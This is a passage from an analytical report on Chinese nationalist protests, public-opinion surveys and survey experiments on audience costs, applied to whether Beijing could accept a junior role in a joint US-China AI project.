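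The contrast between 1999 and 2001 is hard to explain with either simpler account. A government that couldn't stop nationalist protest would not have kept the streets empty in 2001. And if the state had staged the 1999 protests from the start, it probably would not have let a crowd come so close to overrunning the American embassy, then hurried to take control the next day.

But the two crises differed in other ways. A deadly embassy bombing is probably more provocative than a mid-air collision. In 2001 China was also holding 24 Americans and a plane full of secret equipment, so it had plenty of leverage without protests. And officials who had nearly lost control in 1999 may have decided not to risk it again. Any of these differences could explain why Beijing allowed protests in 1999 but stopped them in 2001, even if it was not trying to send Washington a signal.

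It is also unclear how well the 1999 signal worked. Chinese officials made the protests safer by managing them, but this also made them less convincing to at least some Americans. In her dissertation, Weiss reported that American officials discounted the protests because the government was so visibly involved, and that they warned Beijing not to use the bombing as leverage on WTO entry or Kosovo. A senior American diplomat quoted in her later testimony took the danger more seriously: "This thing got out of control." The diplomat said that the anger was partly directed at the Chinese government and that officials had sent the buses because they feared what students might do in Tiananmen Square.

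### Three waves of protest against Japan

In March 2005, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan endorsed Japan's campaign for a permanent seat on the Security Council and asked for a decision by September. Many Chinese people were already angry about Japanese history textbooks and Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi's visits to Yasukuni, a shrine that honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. Activists started an online petition against the bid, and China's main commercial web portals, which take direction from the government, agreed to host it. When the same activist websites carried a petition against using Japanese high-speed trains in August 2004, the authorities closed it after 22 hours.

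The petition campaign moved into the streets and then grew into marches, which reached Beijing, Guangzhou and Shanghai in April. The police knew the plans in advance. They told Japanese diplomats to move their cars, told prominent activists to stay home, and lined the routes with cordons. The crowds were still much larger than many people expected. Some marchers told Weiss they had joined because a friend phoned from the march to say it was really happening.

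Chinese diplomats had been vague about Japan's bid, but they now opposed it openly, and on 1 July China's UN ambassador threatened a veto. Washington had strongly supported Japan in March, but it later insisted on consensus, and in August it agreed with China to oppose the plan to give permanent seats to Japan, Germany, India and Brazil. The plan never came to a vote. The marches had ended long before. In late April, when Koizumi asked to meet President Hu Jintao and dropped his demand for an apology over the damage, the authorities began a nationwide effort to stop them. They sent retired diplomats to lecture students on the importance of relations with Japan and prevented the protests that activists had planned for early May.

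This is some of the best evidence that public anger has changed Chinese policy. A Foreign Ministry official told Weiss that the government had to take a position on the Security Council or it would look weak and lose public confidence. A nationalist intellectual also thought the protests had influenced the government, and a Shanghai activist said that activists knew to withdraw once the government had taken a clear stand.

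But the official had an obvious reason to describe the government as responding to its people. China had never wanted Japan to have a permanent seat, so the public was demanding something the government already leaned toward. The protests may have changed how openly China opposed the bid more than whether it did. The evidence that they influenced Washington is even weaker. Weiss points to the timing of the American shift and to a remark by the US ambassador to the UN, John Bolton, who mentioned the protests when he doubted Japan's chances, but she concedes that more evidence would be desirable.

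The next wave, in 2010, fits the theory poorly. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near islands that Japan controls as the Senkaku and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain. Chinese authorities allowed only small protests, closed nationalist web forums, and invited activists to "drink tea" with the police before 18 September, the anniversary of Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. When Japan extended the captain's detention, Beijing postponed talks on shared gas fields and arrested four Japanese employees of a construction company. News media also reported that it had effectively halted exports of rare earths, metals that Japanese manufacturers needed. Japan released the captain on 24 September.

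The larger protests came three weeks later, between 16 and 26 October, in about two dozen provincial cities. Some banners complained about house prices or called for multiparty competition. Police let thousands of people march in Chongqing for two hours before dispersing them, but stopped planned protests in Shenzhen, Changsha and Nanjing. Schools in Changsha held extra weekend classes to keep students away. By then Japan had released the captain, so these protests could not have helped to free him. Weiss says it is unclear how far the government authorised them.

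The 2010 crisis also supports an objection Zuo raises in *Weiss, Powerful Patriots*, a critical review of the book. Zuo argues that a government can show firmness through military manoeuvres or economic pressure, so stopping a protest doesn't show that it wants to compromise. In September 2010 Beijing stopped protests and put heavy pressure on Japan within the same few days, so Japanese officials would have been wrong to take the halt to protests as a sign of flexibility.

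In 2012 the Japanese government may have made a mistake of this kind. It planned to buy three of the disputed islands from their private owner to keep them from Tokyo's nationalist governor, and it seems to have thought Beijing would tolerate this. After activists from Hong Kong and Japan landed on the islands in August, nearly sixty protests took place in Chinese cities. Hu personally warned Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda on 9 September, but Noda's government announced the purchase the next day.

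Beijing responded by declaring territorial baselines around the islands, sending more patrol ships, and allowing much larger protests. On 18 September people marched in more than 125 cities. Protesters in Qingdao burned a Panasonic factory and wrecked a Toyota dealership. *Nationalism and Anti-Japan Demonstrations in China* (Weiss 2012), written during the protests, mentions slogans calling for Japan's extermination. Some protesters also attacked government offices or demanded unpaid wages. Others carried portraits of Mao, which observers took as possible support for Bo Xilai, a recently purged Politburo member. The authorities then ended the protests, and police in Beijing texted residents to stay away from the Japanese embassy.

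Noda admitted the reaction was larger than he had expected, but Japan kept the islands it had bought. It also chose not to confront the Chinese patrols, which became permanent. The protests may have helped persuade Japanese officials that resisting the patrols was too risky, though the patrol ships themselves probably had more influence. Weiss suspects that China's restraint in September 2010 led Japan to underestimate China in 2012.

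### Which cities protested in 2012

Wallace and Weiss's *The Political Geography of Nationalist Protest in China* (2015) examines why people marched in some Chinese cities but not in others on the same day, a difference that diplomacy can't explain. It uses data on 377 anti-Japanese protests in 2012, which took place in 208 of China's 287 prefectural cities (administrative units that usually include surrounding towns and countryside).

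Protest was more likely where the state had promoted patriotism more heavily. It was also more likely in cities with many students and migrants, who tend to have fewer family and work obligations. So both official teaching and citizens' ability to organise seem to have mattered. Protest was less likely in cities with more unemployed graduates or larger ethnic minority populations, and more likely where local leaders were well established. Wallace and Weiss interpret these last patterns as a sign that local officials acted on a fear of unrest.

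Officials had reason to be careful about nationalist protests, which may have harmed some of their careers. *The Political and Economic Consequences of Nationalist Protest in China* (2018), which used the same protest data, found that top Party leaders in cities with early and fairly spontaneous protests were less likely to be promoted afterwards. None of these leaders had conceded anything to Japan, so the Party seems to have cared more about whether they could keep order.

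The city data can't fully separate what citizens wanted from what officials allowed. A city without protests might have had little anger or many police. Weiss faced a similar problem when she compared anti-Japanese protest from 1978 to 2005 in mainland China and Hong Kong, where people had far more freedom to demonstrate. She found that such protest was rarer on the mainland and concluded that it would probably increase if China became more democratic. Zuo doubts that the type of regime matters so much, because nationalism built on resentment of foreigners is common in newer states of every kind. But if Weiss is right, a lack of protest on the mainland is poor evidence that people don't mind a concession.

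### Diversion, steam and lost control

Many observers think the Chinese government allows nationalist protests in order to distract people from problems at home or let them vent their anger. Commentators have often said this about the protests of 2010, when young people had many domestic complaints.

Weiss replies that neither idea explains why the police so often stop these protests. If protesting at the American embassy made students easier to govern, the government should have welcomed it in 2001. She also argues that directing anger at foreigners does little for the Party's legitimacy unless the Party can point to a diplomatic success or at least to tough countermeasures. Without either, the Party has only reminded people of an insult it did not answer.

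The city data support her to some extent. Officials who wanted to relieve discontent would probably have allowed more protest in cities with many unemployed graduates, but those cities saw less. Officials may still have used protest as a safety valve on a smaller scale, as police seem to have done in Chongqing in 2010 when they gave protesters two hours.

A more serious rival explanation is that the government sometimes loses control. On this view, officials fear looking like traitors if they stop a patriotic march, so they let it happen and try to guide it. Weiss points out that the police have often detained activists the night before a protest or broken up a crowd as soon as it formed, which shows that the government can usually prevent a protest it knows about in advance. This evidence is less persuasive for the first night in 1999, when students reacted within hours to unexpected news.

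Weiss's theory applies only when officials can prevent a protest but can't be sure of ending it safely once it starts. If they could safely end any march at any time, allowing one would carry no risk, and foreigners would learn nothing from it. If they could never stop one, a march would show only that people were angry. Foreigners often can't tell how much control officials have. Weiss admits that weak states send a noisier signal for this reason, though she adds that a leader surprised by a protest still has an incentive to placate the protesters with a tougher foreign policy.

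Another explanation is that factions at the top encourage protests to hurt their rivals. Weiss objects that factional rivalry is always present in politics, so it can't explain why protest happens in some crises and not in others. But rivalry is more intense in some years than in others. In 2012 the Party was changing its top leadership and dealing with Bo's disgrace, and it is possible that no official wanted to send police against patriotic protesters just before the succession.

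The absence of protests over Taiwan is a problem for every account of when Beijing allows protest. In *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), an interview with The Diplomat about her book, Weiss said that such protests could alienate Taiwanese voters and force Beijing into military action. Beijing therefore shows resolve in other ways, such as the missile exercises of the mid-1990s. This explanation is sensible, but it means that permission to protest is a poor measure of how much an issue matters to Beijing, and that the lack of protests over Taiwan is not evidence that China is flexible about it.

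### How large a protest would a government want?

Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, built a mathematical model of this choice. An autocrat is in a dispute with a foreign enemy, and the dispute is vital to her with probability φ. She sets a media policy before learning whether it is vital. The news always reports a vital dispute truthfully, but it also describes a non-vital dispute as vital with probability β, so a higher β means more nationalist bias.

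Citizens know how biased the media are, and they decide whether following the news is worth the effort. People protest only if they follow the news and it calls the dispute vital. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the dispute really is vital when the news says so is:

φ / (φ + (1 − φ)β)

Suppose a dispute has a 50% chance of being vital (φ = 0.5). If the media have no bias (β = 0), people who hear that the dispute is vital can be certain that it is. If β is 0.5, they can be two-thirds sure. If β is 1, the media call every dispute vital, so people learn nothing from the news, nobody follows it, and nobody protests. In this model, the autocrat gets a larger crowd by making the media more honest, contrary to the usual assumption that propaganda increases protest turnout.

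A larger crowd is more likely to make the enemy back down, but also more likely to turn on the regime. Krosin and Shaver assume that the first effect weakens as the crowd grows, while the second accelerates. In one illustration, if z is the share of citizens who protest, the enemy backs down with probability √z and the crowd turns on the regime with probability z²:

- If 25 percent of citizens protest, the enemy backs down 50 percent of the time and the crowd turns on the regime about 6 percent of the time.
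- If 81 percent protest, the figures are 90 percent and about 66 percent.

An autocrat facing these odds would usually want a moderate crowd or none. Krosin and Shaver call protest a "blunt" tool because the autocrat can't frighten the enemy without endangering herself. They also call it "soft" because even the largest crowd she can raise may be too small to change the enemy's mind. In the model, she is more inclined to use protest when war would be very damaging, and less inclined when she would probably win.

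The model is useful for thinking about the trade-off, but it assumes the most disputed step in the argument, that foreigners yield more often to bigger crowds. It also leaves out how protest makes it harder for a leader to concede. In the model, the crowd is just as likely to turn on the autocrat if she fights as if she concedes, so conceding is no riskier for her. Its account of the media doesn't match what happened in China in 2005, when the main news sites covered the petitions heavily but went quiet during the big marches, and some people learned of the marches by phone.

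### The public opinion card

Chinese officials also invoke public anger when there are no protests. In June 1987 Deng Xiaoping told visiting Japanese ministers that students felt strongly about relations with Japan. If more problems arose, he said, "It will become impossible to control them." He wanted his visitors to understand his position.

Chinese negotiators can gain by claiming that a concession would provoke protests, whether or not it is true. Suppose Washington would give Beijing up to 40 percent of the votes in a joint AI project, and Beijing would secretly settle for 25. If Chinese officials convince the Americans that anything below 35 would bring crowds into the streets, they may get 35, gaining 10 points without conceding anything in return. The Americans have no easy way to check the claim. Chinese activists understand this tactic. One told Weiss that the government uses activists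 when it suits and suppresses them when it doesn't, so that it can "play the public opinion card".

Chinese leaders' claims that public opinion constrains them can be true even when they are diplomatically useful. Deng spoke six months after student protests helped bring down Hu Yaobang, and two years before he sent the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. A senior Chinese diplomat told Weiss that he worried about how influential public opinion had become and about its "irrational voices". He may have been sincere, or he may have said this to an American academic for diplomatic advantage.

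Beijing's suppression of dissent makes it harder to believe that nationalist opinion constrains its leaders. If censors delete moderate opinions, foreigners can learn very little from unanimous anger on the Chinese internet. Weiss argues Chinese nationalism would be more convincing abroad if people could safely disagree with it. She also thinks foreigners can be too cynical, and that a foreign government that dismisses real anger as staged may push Chinese leaders further than they can safely go.

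The political scientist Andrew Chubb tested whether people abroad find Chinese public anger credible. His study, Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, surveyed roughly 1,000 people in each of eleven countries in 2022, including Japan, India, Australia and Vietnam. Respondents read about an accidental clash with Chinese forces, which both governments were keeping secret while China made private threats. They estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment, or back down. They then read that Beijing had made the crisis public, with either an official threat, a wave of online calls for war, or mass street protests, and answered the same questions again.

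The publicity had no consistent effect. It led 43 percent of respondents to think that China was more resolved, and 39 percent to think that it was less. People tended to become more confident that China wouldn't back down, especially after reading about street protests, as Weiss would expect. But more people lowered than raised their estimate of the chance that China would use force, and of the three kinds of publicity, street protests did the least to suggest that China would escalate. Some Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seem to have seen the protests as a safety valve. Singaporeans were the most inclined to believe that Chinese anger was real, while the Vietnamese tended to dismiss anger expressed online but take street protests seriously.

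Public anger also did little to make people want to compromise. About 60 to 65 percent didn't change their minds about what their own government should do. Nearly 20 percent became more favourable to sending military reinforcements, while 17 percent became less favourable. The difference is small, and some people would probably have changed their answers if simply asked again. Chubb concludes that displays of Chinese nationalism are more likely to provoke foreigners than to deter them.

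His respondents were ordinary citizens, none of them American. A US official negotiating over AI would have intelligence reports and years of experience with Chinese counterparts, and might be harder to convince, as some officials were in 1999. That official would also have few recent protests to judge from, since every large wave of protest Weiss studied took place before Xi Jinping became leader in November 2012.

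## How nationalist is the Chinese public, and can the surveys be trusted?

Because there have been few recent protests to study, researchers learn what Chinese people think of foreign policy mostly from surveys, which also reach people who would never join a march. Surveys can help show that the public dislikes concessions, but researchers disagree about what Chinese people believe and how honestly they answer.

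### Is nationalism rising?

In the 2000s and 2010s, journalists and scholars often wrote that nationalism was rising in China, especially among the young, and forcing leaders into tougher foreign policies. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston checked this against the Beijing Area Study, a survey of the city's residents that he and researchers at Peking University ran eleven times between 1998 and 2015. From 2002, respondents said how strongly they agreed with three statements: that they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, that China is "a better country than most others", and that everyone should support their government "even when it is wrong".

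Between 2002 and 2015, the share who strongly agreed with the first and third statements fell sharply, and more people agreed only "somewhat", according to ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings*, a summary of Johnston's results. Strong agreement that China is better than most countries rose slightly, while incomes and infrastructure in Beijing improved greatly. Respondents born after 1978 were consistently less likely than older people to agree strongly with any of the statements. In 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics, young people's nationalism surged, and more than 70 percent said they preferred Chinese citizenship to any other. By 2015 barely a quarter strongly agreed with the nationalist statements. Strongly negative views of the United States and Japan had hardly changed since 2000.

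Johnston concluded that popular nationalism was not rising. He suggested that elite opinion, the preferences of top leaders or other factors might better explain why China had become more coercive in its maritime disputes.

Johnston's *The correlates of nationalism in Beijing public opinion, 1998-2002* found that middle-class, educated and well-travelled residents were less nationalistic than others. Beijing is richer and better educated than most of China, so surveys there might understate nationalism nationwide, although a nationwide survey in 2008 that used very similar methods produced almost identical results. The published series stops in 2015, early in Xi's rule. People who moved from agreeing strongly to agreeing somewhat still agreed, so nationalism could have fallen but remained common.

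Weiss approached the subject differently in *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019). Weiss pointed out that most surveys had measured nationalist identity, meaning how people feel about being Chinese, and had paid less attention to what they wanted their government to do abroad. She drew on five surveys from between 1998 and 2016. Cornell University's release on the study, Kelley's *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (2019), describes the samples:

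- two Peking University surveys, which reached nearly 2,600 urban adults and 358 members of the elite;
- a survey of 1,413 urban residents about maritime disputes;
- the Beijing Area Study that Johnston had used;
- a survey of 5,445 internet users, which Weiss directed with Allan Dafoe of Yale.

Majorities wanted China to spend more on defence and rely more on its military, and were willing to send troops to reclaim disputed islands. Internet users and elites were more hawkish than the general public, and the young more hawkish than the old. But the answers depended on the wording. Weiss told Kelley that support for sending troops would drop by 20 percent if the question implied that they would have to fight.

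Johnston and Weiss can both be right. A young woman in Beijing might think that China is no better than Canada and that her government makes plenty of mistakes, and still want the navy to take back an island. Also, Johnston measured change over time, while Weiss mainly measured how common certain opinions were.

The evidence on whether young people are more hawkish is less settled. *Public opinion in a rising power* cites a 2022 study by Pang, Pan and Lin that disputes the idea that China's growing power has produced a hawkish younger generation, but criticises its reliance on a convenience sample of college students. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, which reports on two online surveys from 2021, describes younger respondents as more hawkish, but its regression results show no statistically significant effect of age in either survey.

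One of Johnston's three statements, that everyone should support the government even when it is wrong, is also an odd measure of the kind of nationalism that might constrain a leader. People who agree with it are unlikely to turn on the government for giving way to Washington. If fewer people strongly agree, measured nationalism falls, but leaders may have less automatic support for an unpopular concession.

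### A rival worth dealing with

Four more recent surveys asked about the United States directly. The Carter Center, a charity that former president Jimmy Carter founded, ran two of them with Emory University and worked on a third with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, ran the fourth.

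| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carter Center and Emory** | September 2024 | 2,211 complete responses, ages 18 to 54 | Online, with quotas for age, gender and region |
| **Chicago Council and Carter Center** | 25 April to 16 June 2025 | 1,002 adults | Phone calls to random mobile numbers |
| **Tsinghua** | July and September 2025 | 2,000 valid responses from adults | Online, with quotas based on the census |
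| **China Pulse (Carter Center and Emory)** | 27 October 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 2,506 adults | A survey company's panel, with quotas |

In the most recent survey, China Pulse, 73 percent of respondents agreed that "the United States poses a threat to China's national security" (translated from the Chinese) and 14 percent disagreed (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, *Threat and Opportunity*, 2026). In a preliminary survey of 1,428 people the previous summer, 61 percent had agreed. Of the China Pulse respondents who saw a threat, 83 percent chose Taiwan as part of it and 80 percent chose international trade and economics, or about 61 and 58 percent of the whole sample. Far fewer chose American political values.

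Three-quarters of the same respondents said the two countries had common interests in trade, 71 percent in global security, and 68 percent in technological innovation. Since 73 percent saw the United States as a threat, at least 41 percent of the sample must have both seen it as a threat and thought the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation, assuming everyone answered both questions.

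The phone survey, reported in Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, found a similar mixture. In it, 83 percent said the United States was not a friend to China, but only 15 percent wanted Beijing mainly to limit American power. Another 23 percent wanted mainly friendly cooperation, and 61 percent wanted Beijing to do whichever was appropriate at the time. In the online survey of September 2024, reported in Zeller, Sexton and colleagues' *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (2025), about 70 percent agreed that friendly and peaceful relations with the United States were necessary for China's prosperity.

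In *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, 79 percent of respondents said the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, while 15 percent said it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. Yet nearly half thought trade since China joined the WTO had benefited both countries equally, and another 32 percent thought China had gained more.

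Most of these respondents seem to see the United States as a rival that China should still do business with. That would not rule out a joint AI project, but the published results of the four surveys include no questions about joint AI development with the United States or letting foreign inspectors into Chinese sites.

The closest questions concern AI risk and chips. In the Tsinghua survey, about 30 percent rated uncontrolled general or super-intelligent AI as a high or relatively high threat to China, half the share who said the same about strategic competition with the United States. China Pulse asked how Beijing should respond if Washington kept restricting chip exports. Forty percent chose restricting rare earth exports, 35 percent investing more in Chinese chips, and 21 percent getting round the restrictions through third countries. Only 4 percent chose direct negotiations with the United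 States, according to the Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*. Respondents seem to have picked one answer each, so many of the other 96 percent might also accept talks. But the low figure is a reason not to read too much into the 68 percent who saw a common interest in technological innovation, since people can easily agree that the two countries share an interest without supporting any particular deal.

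### Equal treatment

The surveys give more direct evidence on whether the public would accept a junior role for China, because several of them asked about China's standing. In the phone survey, 69 percent said that China's unique character made it the greatest country in the world. When asked what role China should play in the world, 48 percent chose shared leadership, 41 percent chose dominance and 11 percent chose no leadership role, according to *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues. The question did not offer a smaller share of leadership than America's, so it doesn't show how many would have accepted one. But probably few of the 41 percent who chose dominance would be content with 20 percent of the votes in an AI project.

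In the same survey, 77 percent agreed that China should be more willing to make decisions within the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to compromise on policies that were not its first choice. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants Beijing to accept joint rules. However, respondents were agreeing to compromise in an organisation where China has as much formal power as the United States, including a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council. A junior partner in an AI project would lack that protection.

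When China Pulse asked people how the trade conflict would end, 57 percent predicted a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides, 29 percent predicted great concessions by the United States, and 5 percent predicted great concessions by China. The Carter Center's report describes this as a public that expects to be treated as an equal. "Expects" could be read as "demands," but the question asked only for a prediction, and someone can predict a balanced deal without being angry about a worse one. A better sign that people would resist unequal terms is that 62 percent wanted China to retaliate if Washington started another trade war, even if doing so harmed China's own economy.

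When Tsinghua asked people why they supported trade countermeasures, 79 to 85 percent, depending on the group, said they wanted to safeguard national dignity. Fewer chose protecting industries or gaining leverage in negotiations. If people feel the same way about AI, Beijing might find it hard to win public support for a junior role by pointing to material benefits, such as faster access to models or more chips.

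Respondents may also care more about some kinds of concession than others. In the 2024 online survey, almost 80 percent wanted China to maintain its territorial claims against India even if this led to conflict, while 20 percent preferred to negotiate and compromise. It isn't clear whether Chinese people would see voting shares in an AI laboratory as more like a territorial claim or more like a tariff.

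### Nationalists and authoritarians

The political scientist Naima Green-Riley thinks that researchers pay too much attention to nationalism when explaining hostility to foreigners. Her *Beyond Nationalism* distinguishes nationalism, or loyalty to one's country, from authoritarianism, a personal disposition to value tradition, obedience and deference to the majority. A retired teacher might be very proud of China and also enjoy working with foreigners, while her neighbour, who is no prouder, might think that young people have lost their morals and that outsiders are making the problem worse.

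Green-Riley measured nationalism with the same three statements as the Beijing Area Study. To measure authoritarianism, she adapted a 20-statement scale that the psychologist Bob Altemeyer wrote for Western countries. For example, she replaced a reference to God's laws with one to traditional moral codes, and a statement about nudist camps with one about polyamory. A survey firm put the questions to 989 people online in April and May 2024. She then used regressions to compare people who differed on one trait but were similar in the other traits and in characteristics such as age, education and income.

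Authoritarianism predicted support for Chinese military action abroad better than nationalism did. Authoritarians were also less likely to favour cooperation with other countries, while nationalists were more likely to favour it. Authoritarians were the most inclined to say that Chinese people are justified in refusing to do business with Americans or travel to America because they feel America has harmed China.

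If this pattern holds more widely, counting people who are proud of China will exaggerate how many would oppose an AI agreement. Who proposes the agreement might also matter. The authoritarians in the survey wanted China to be more active in the world but were less keen on working jointly with other countries. But they also tend to trust established authority, so they might go along with a junior role if Xi endorsed it. Green-Riley did not test this.

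Green-Riley's pilot sample was not representative of China, with more women and more young, urban, educated and wealthy people than the general population. The two measures also overlap, since the statement about supporting a government that is wrong could easily belong on a scale of obedience. Researchers disagree about how nationalists feel about the Party. Green-Riley says both traits predict support for it, but Zhong (2020), in *Why Do Chinese Democrats Tend to Be More Nationalistic*, found that more nationalistic people in Chinese cities tended to support the political system less. Nationalists like those in Zhong's study would be more dangerous to a leader who made a concession, because they have less loyalty to keep them from blaming him.

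### Who answers, and what nobody asks

Online surveys in China tend to miss the old, the poor and the less educated. About two-thirds of Gueorguiev's respondents in 2021 had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10 percent of Chinese internet users. The Carter Center's 2024 survey left out everyone over 54. Quotas can give a sample the right number of people from each region or age group, but they can't correct for differences between, say, retired farmers who join online panels and those who don't.

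This could bias the results in either direction. Weiss found internet users more hawkish than the general public, so an online sample might exaggerate hostility. But in the phone survey, people with a university degree were more likely to prefer shared leadership to dominance (57 to 35 percent), and older people were more likely to favour dominance. A young, educated sample might therefore understate how many people would object to a junior role.

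Random phone calls avoid some of these problems. But the callers completed only 1,002 interviews from a list of 91,806 numbers, and people who talk to a stranger about foreign policy may differ from those who hang up. Respondents also had to answer aloud on a government-owned network. Gueorguiev thinks people are more honest about sensitive subjects online than face to face.

Question wording can change the results a great deal. In September 2024, 33 percent of respondents viewed the United States unfavourably and 43 percent were neutral. In the 2025 phone survey, where the only published answers were "friend" and "not a friend", 83 percent said it was not a friend. Relations worsened between the two surveys, but the lack of a middle option probably explains much of the difference.

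Some people also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In the 2024 survey, 55 percent agreed that China should not use force against Taiwan under any circumstances. But when asked how long China should wait before using force, only 18 percent said that no military action was needed, and the most common answer was within five years. At least 37 percent of respondents therefore ruled out force in one answer and set a deadline for it in the other. The second question was worded as if China might use force, and many people may have gone along with that premise.

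The published reports also contain mistakes. Tsinghua's report gives total support for trade countermeasures as 85 percent of respondents but "complete support" as 94.78 percent, which is impossible because complete support is part of the total. It also gives complete support as 56 percent in one group and 49 percent in another, which are possible figures.

There is some evidence that Chinese respondents are not just saying whatever comes to mind. According to CSIS's *Public Opinion in China*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu compared surveys from 2012 to 2014 with others from 2018 and 2019 and found that people's views on politics, economics and foreign policy were correlated in predictable ways, and that the pattern lasted. If people were answering carelessly or all repeating the same official line, the surveys would not show this pattern.

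A more serious limitation is that researchers avoid the questions that would reveal most about whether opinion constrains leaders. The Chicago Council left out all questions about domestic politics to avoid sensitive subjects. Green-Riley dropped direct questions about obeying the government because respondents might overstate their agreement for fear of repercussions. In these surveys, researchers did not ask respondents whether they would think less of Xi for accepting foreign inspectors, or whether they would protest. The surveys therefore measure dislike of the United States, and sometimes dislike of concessions, but not willingness to punish a leader. Some researchers have tried to measure that willingness indirectly with survey experiments.

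### Hidden opinions

Preference falsification is a problem even for the questions researchers do ask. Someone who thinks her answers might reach the police or her employer has good reason to say what the government wants to hear. Researchers can't detect this by asking her whether she is being honest.

A list experiment tries to get round the problem by letting people answer without revealing their opinion on the sensitive question. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees, for example, three harmless statements such as "I enjoy watching basketball", and each person says how many of them are true, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements at the same rate, so any difference between their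 averages comes from the sensitive one. Suppose the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.5:

2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6, so about 60 percent support the Party.

If 93 percent of similar people say that they support the Party when asked directly, about 33 percent are probably hiding their real view.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* When they asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 percent. They treated these figures as an upper bound, because some people may doubt that the list hides their answers. They also estimated that fear of repression deters about 40 percent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the regime.

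List experiments have their own weaknesses. A respondent who says that none of the four statements is true reveals that she doesn't support the Party, so researchers have to choose the harmless statements so that nearly everyone will agree with at least one. A longer list may also make people count less carefully. The estimates are also less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question put to all 1,000. These problems could explain part of the gap that Carter, Carter and Schick found, but probably not most of it.

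Their results don't show that Chinese people exaggerate their hostility to the United States, since someone could lie about supporting the Party but sincerely dislike America. Researchers could use the same method, a list experiment, to study whether people think China should accept a smaller vote than the United States, which would be much more useful here.

Without one, the best guide to the direction of any bias is which answers seem safe to give. Gueorguiev argues that hawkish opinions are safer to express online than dovish ones. Censors may delete a post for being too aggressive, but he thinks they treat this as bad manners and a call for engagement with the West as a more basic error. If people take the same habits into surveys, the surveys will overstate hostility. Suppose that 60 percent of Chinese people really see the United States as a threat, and a third of the rest say they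 do because it seems safer. A survey would then find about 73 percent, the same share as in China Pulse.

People may also hide the most hawkish opinions, because saying that Beijing is too weak on America means criticising the Party. Answers are probably biased towards the government's current position, which can change quickly. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce on 12 May 2025, while the phone survey was under way. Before the announcement, 18 percent of respondents wanted mainly friendly cooperation with the United States, and afterwards 28 percent did. Respondents may have sincerely become more hopeful, or noticed that friendliness was now acceptable. China Pulse fits the second explanation less well. Most of its fieldwork followed another truce in October, yet more people saw the United States as a threat than in the summer.

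If the bias does follow the official position, polls about a joint AI project would overstate opposition before an agreement and understate it afterwards. Suppose 60 percent of Chinese people oppose a junior role in the project. While Beijing is calling for self-reliance, a quarter of the other 40 percent might claim to oppose it too, so a poll would find 70 percent against. After Xi signed an agreement, a quarter of the real opponents might claim to support it, so a poll would find only 45 percent against. An American negotiator who saw both polls might wrongly conclude that many Chinese people had changed their minds.

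## Do Chinese citizens punish their government for backing down or conceding?

Survey experiments partly get around the problem of hidden opinions by comparing how randomly assigned groups respond to slightly different stories. Suppose 40 percent of one group and 52 percent of another disapprove of the government, but a quarter of those who disapprove in each group hide it. The survey would find 30 and 39 percent, shrinking the gap from 12 points to 9. Hidden disapproval is therefore more likely to make a survey understate public punishment than to create a false appearance of it, unless one story makes people much more nervous than the other.

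Political scientists have used this method to study how Chinese citizens react when their government makes an empty threat, breaks a promise, backs down in a crisis, or trades concessions with the United States.

### Empty threats

Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. A Chinese marketing research firm recruited them from its online panel, so they were younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole.

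In the first two waves, 3,261 people took part in a Chinese version of Tomz's American experiment. They read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Versions differed in whether the attacker was a dictatorship or a democracy, whether it was strong or weak, whether it wanted power and resources or was pursuing an old feud, and whether its victory would hurt China's interests. A fifth of respondents read that China stayed out. The rest read that China backed down after making only a verbal threat, displaying force, or fighting with or without Chinese casualties. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the Chinese government had handled the situation.

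Backing down after a verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 percentage points compared with staying out. The effect was 14 points in the second wave but only 5.6 in the first, which was too small for Li and Chen to distinguish from chance. Tomz had found 16 points in the United States, but the two publics reacted differently as the crisis escalated:

| How far the government went before backing down | Extra disapproval in China (points) | Extra disapproval in the United States (points) |
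|---|---|---|
| **Verbal threat** | 12 | 16 |
| **Display of force** | 7.5 | 16 |
| **Use of force, no casualties** | 6.8 | 23 |
| **Use of force, with casualties** | 13 | 32 |

Americans punished their president more for retreating from a deeper commitment, but Chinese respondents didn't, perhaps because, as Li and Chen suggest, they gave their government credit for using its military at all. If so, a Chinese leader can send ships towards a disputed island and later recall them with less public disapproval than an American president would face.

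The Chinese government also lost fewer supporters. In the American experiment, making a verbal threat and then retreating reduced approval by 12 points. In China, it reduced approval by about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra disapproval in China came from people who would otherwise have been neutral.

Retreating from a commitment raised disapproval by 12 points when the attacker's victory would not affect China, but by only 6.6 points when it would hurt China. Americans showed the same pattern. This is probably because many people already disapprove of staying out when their country's interests are at stake, so retreating adds less disapproval. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that people care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier.

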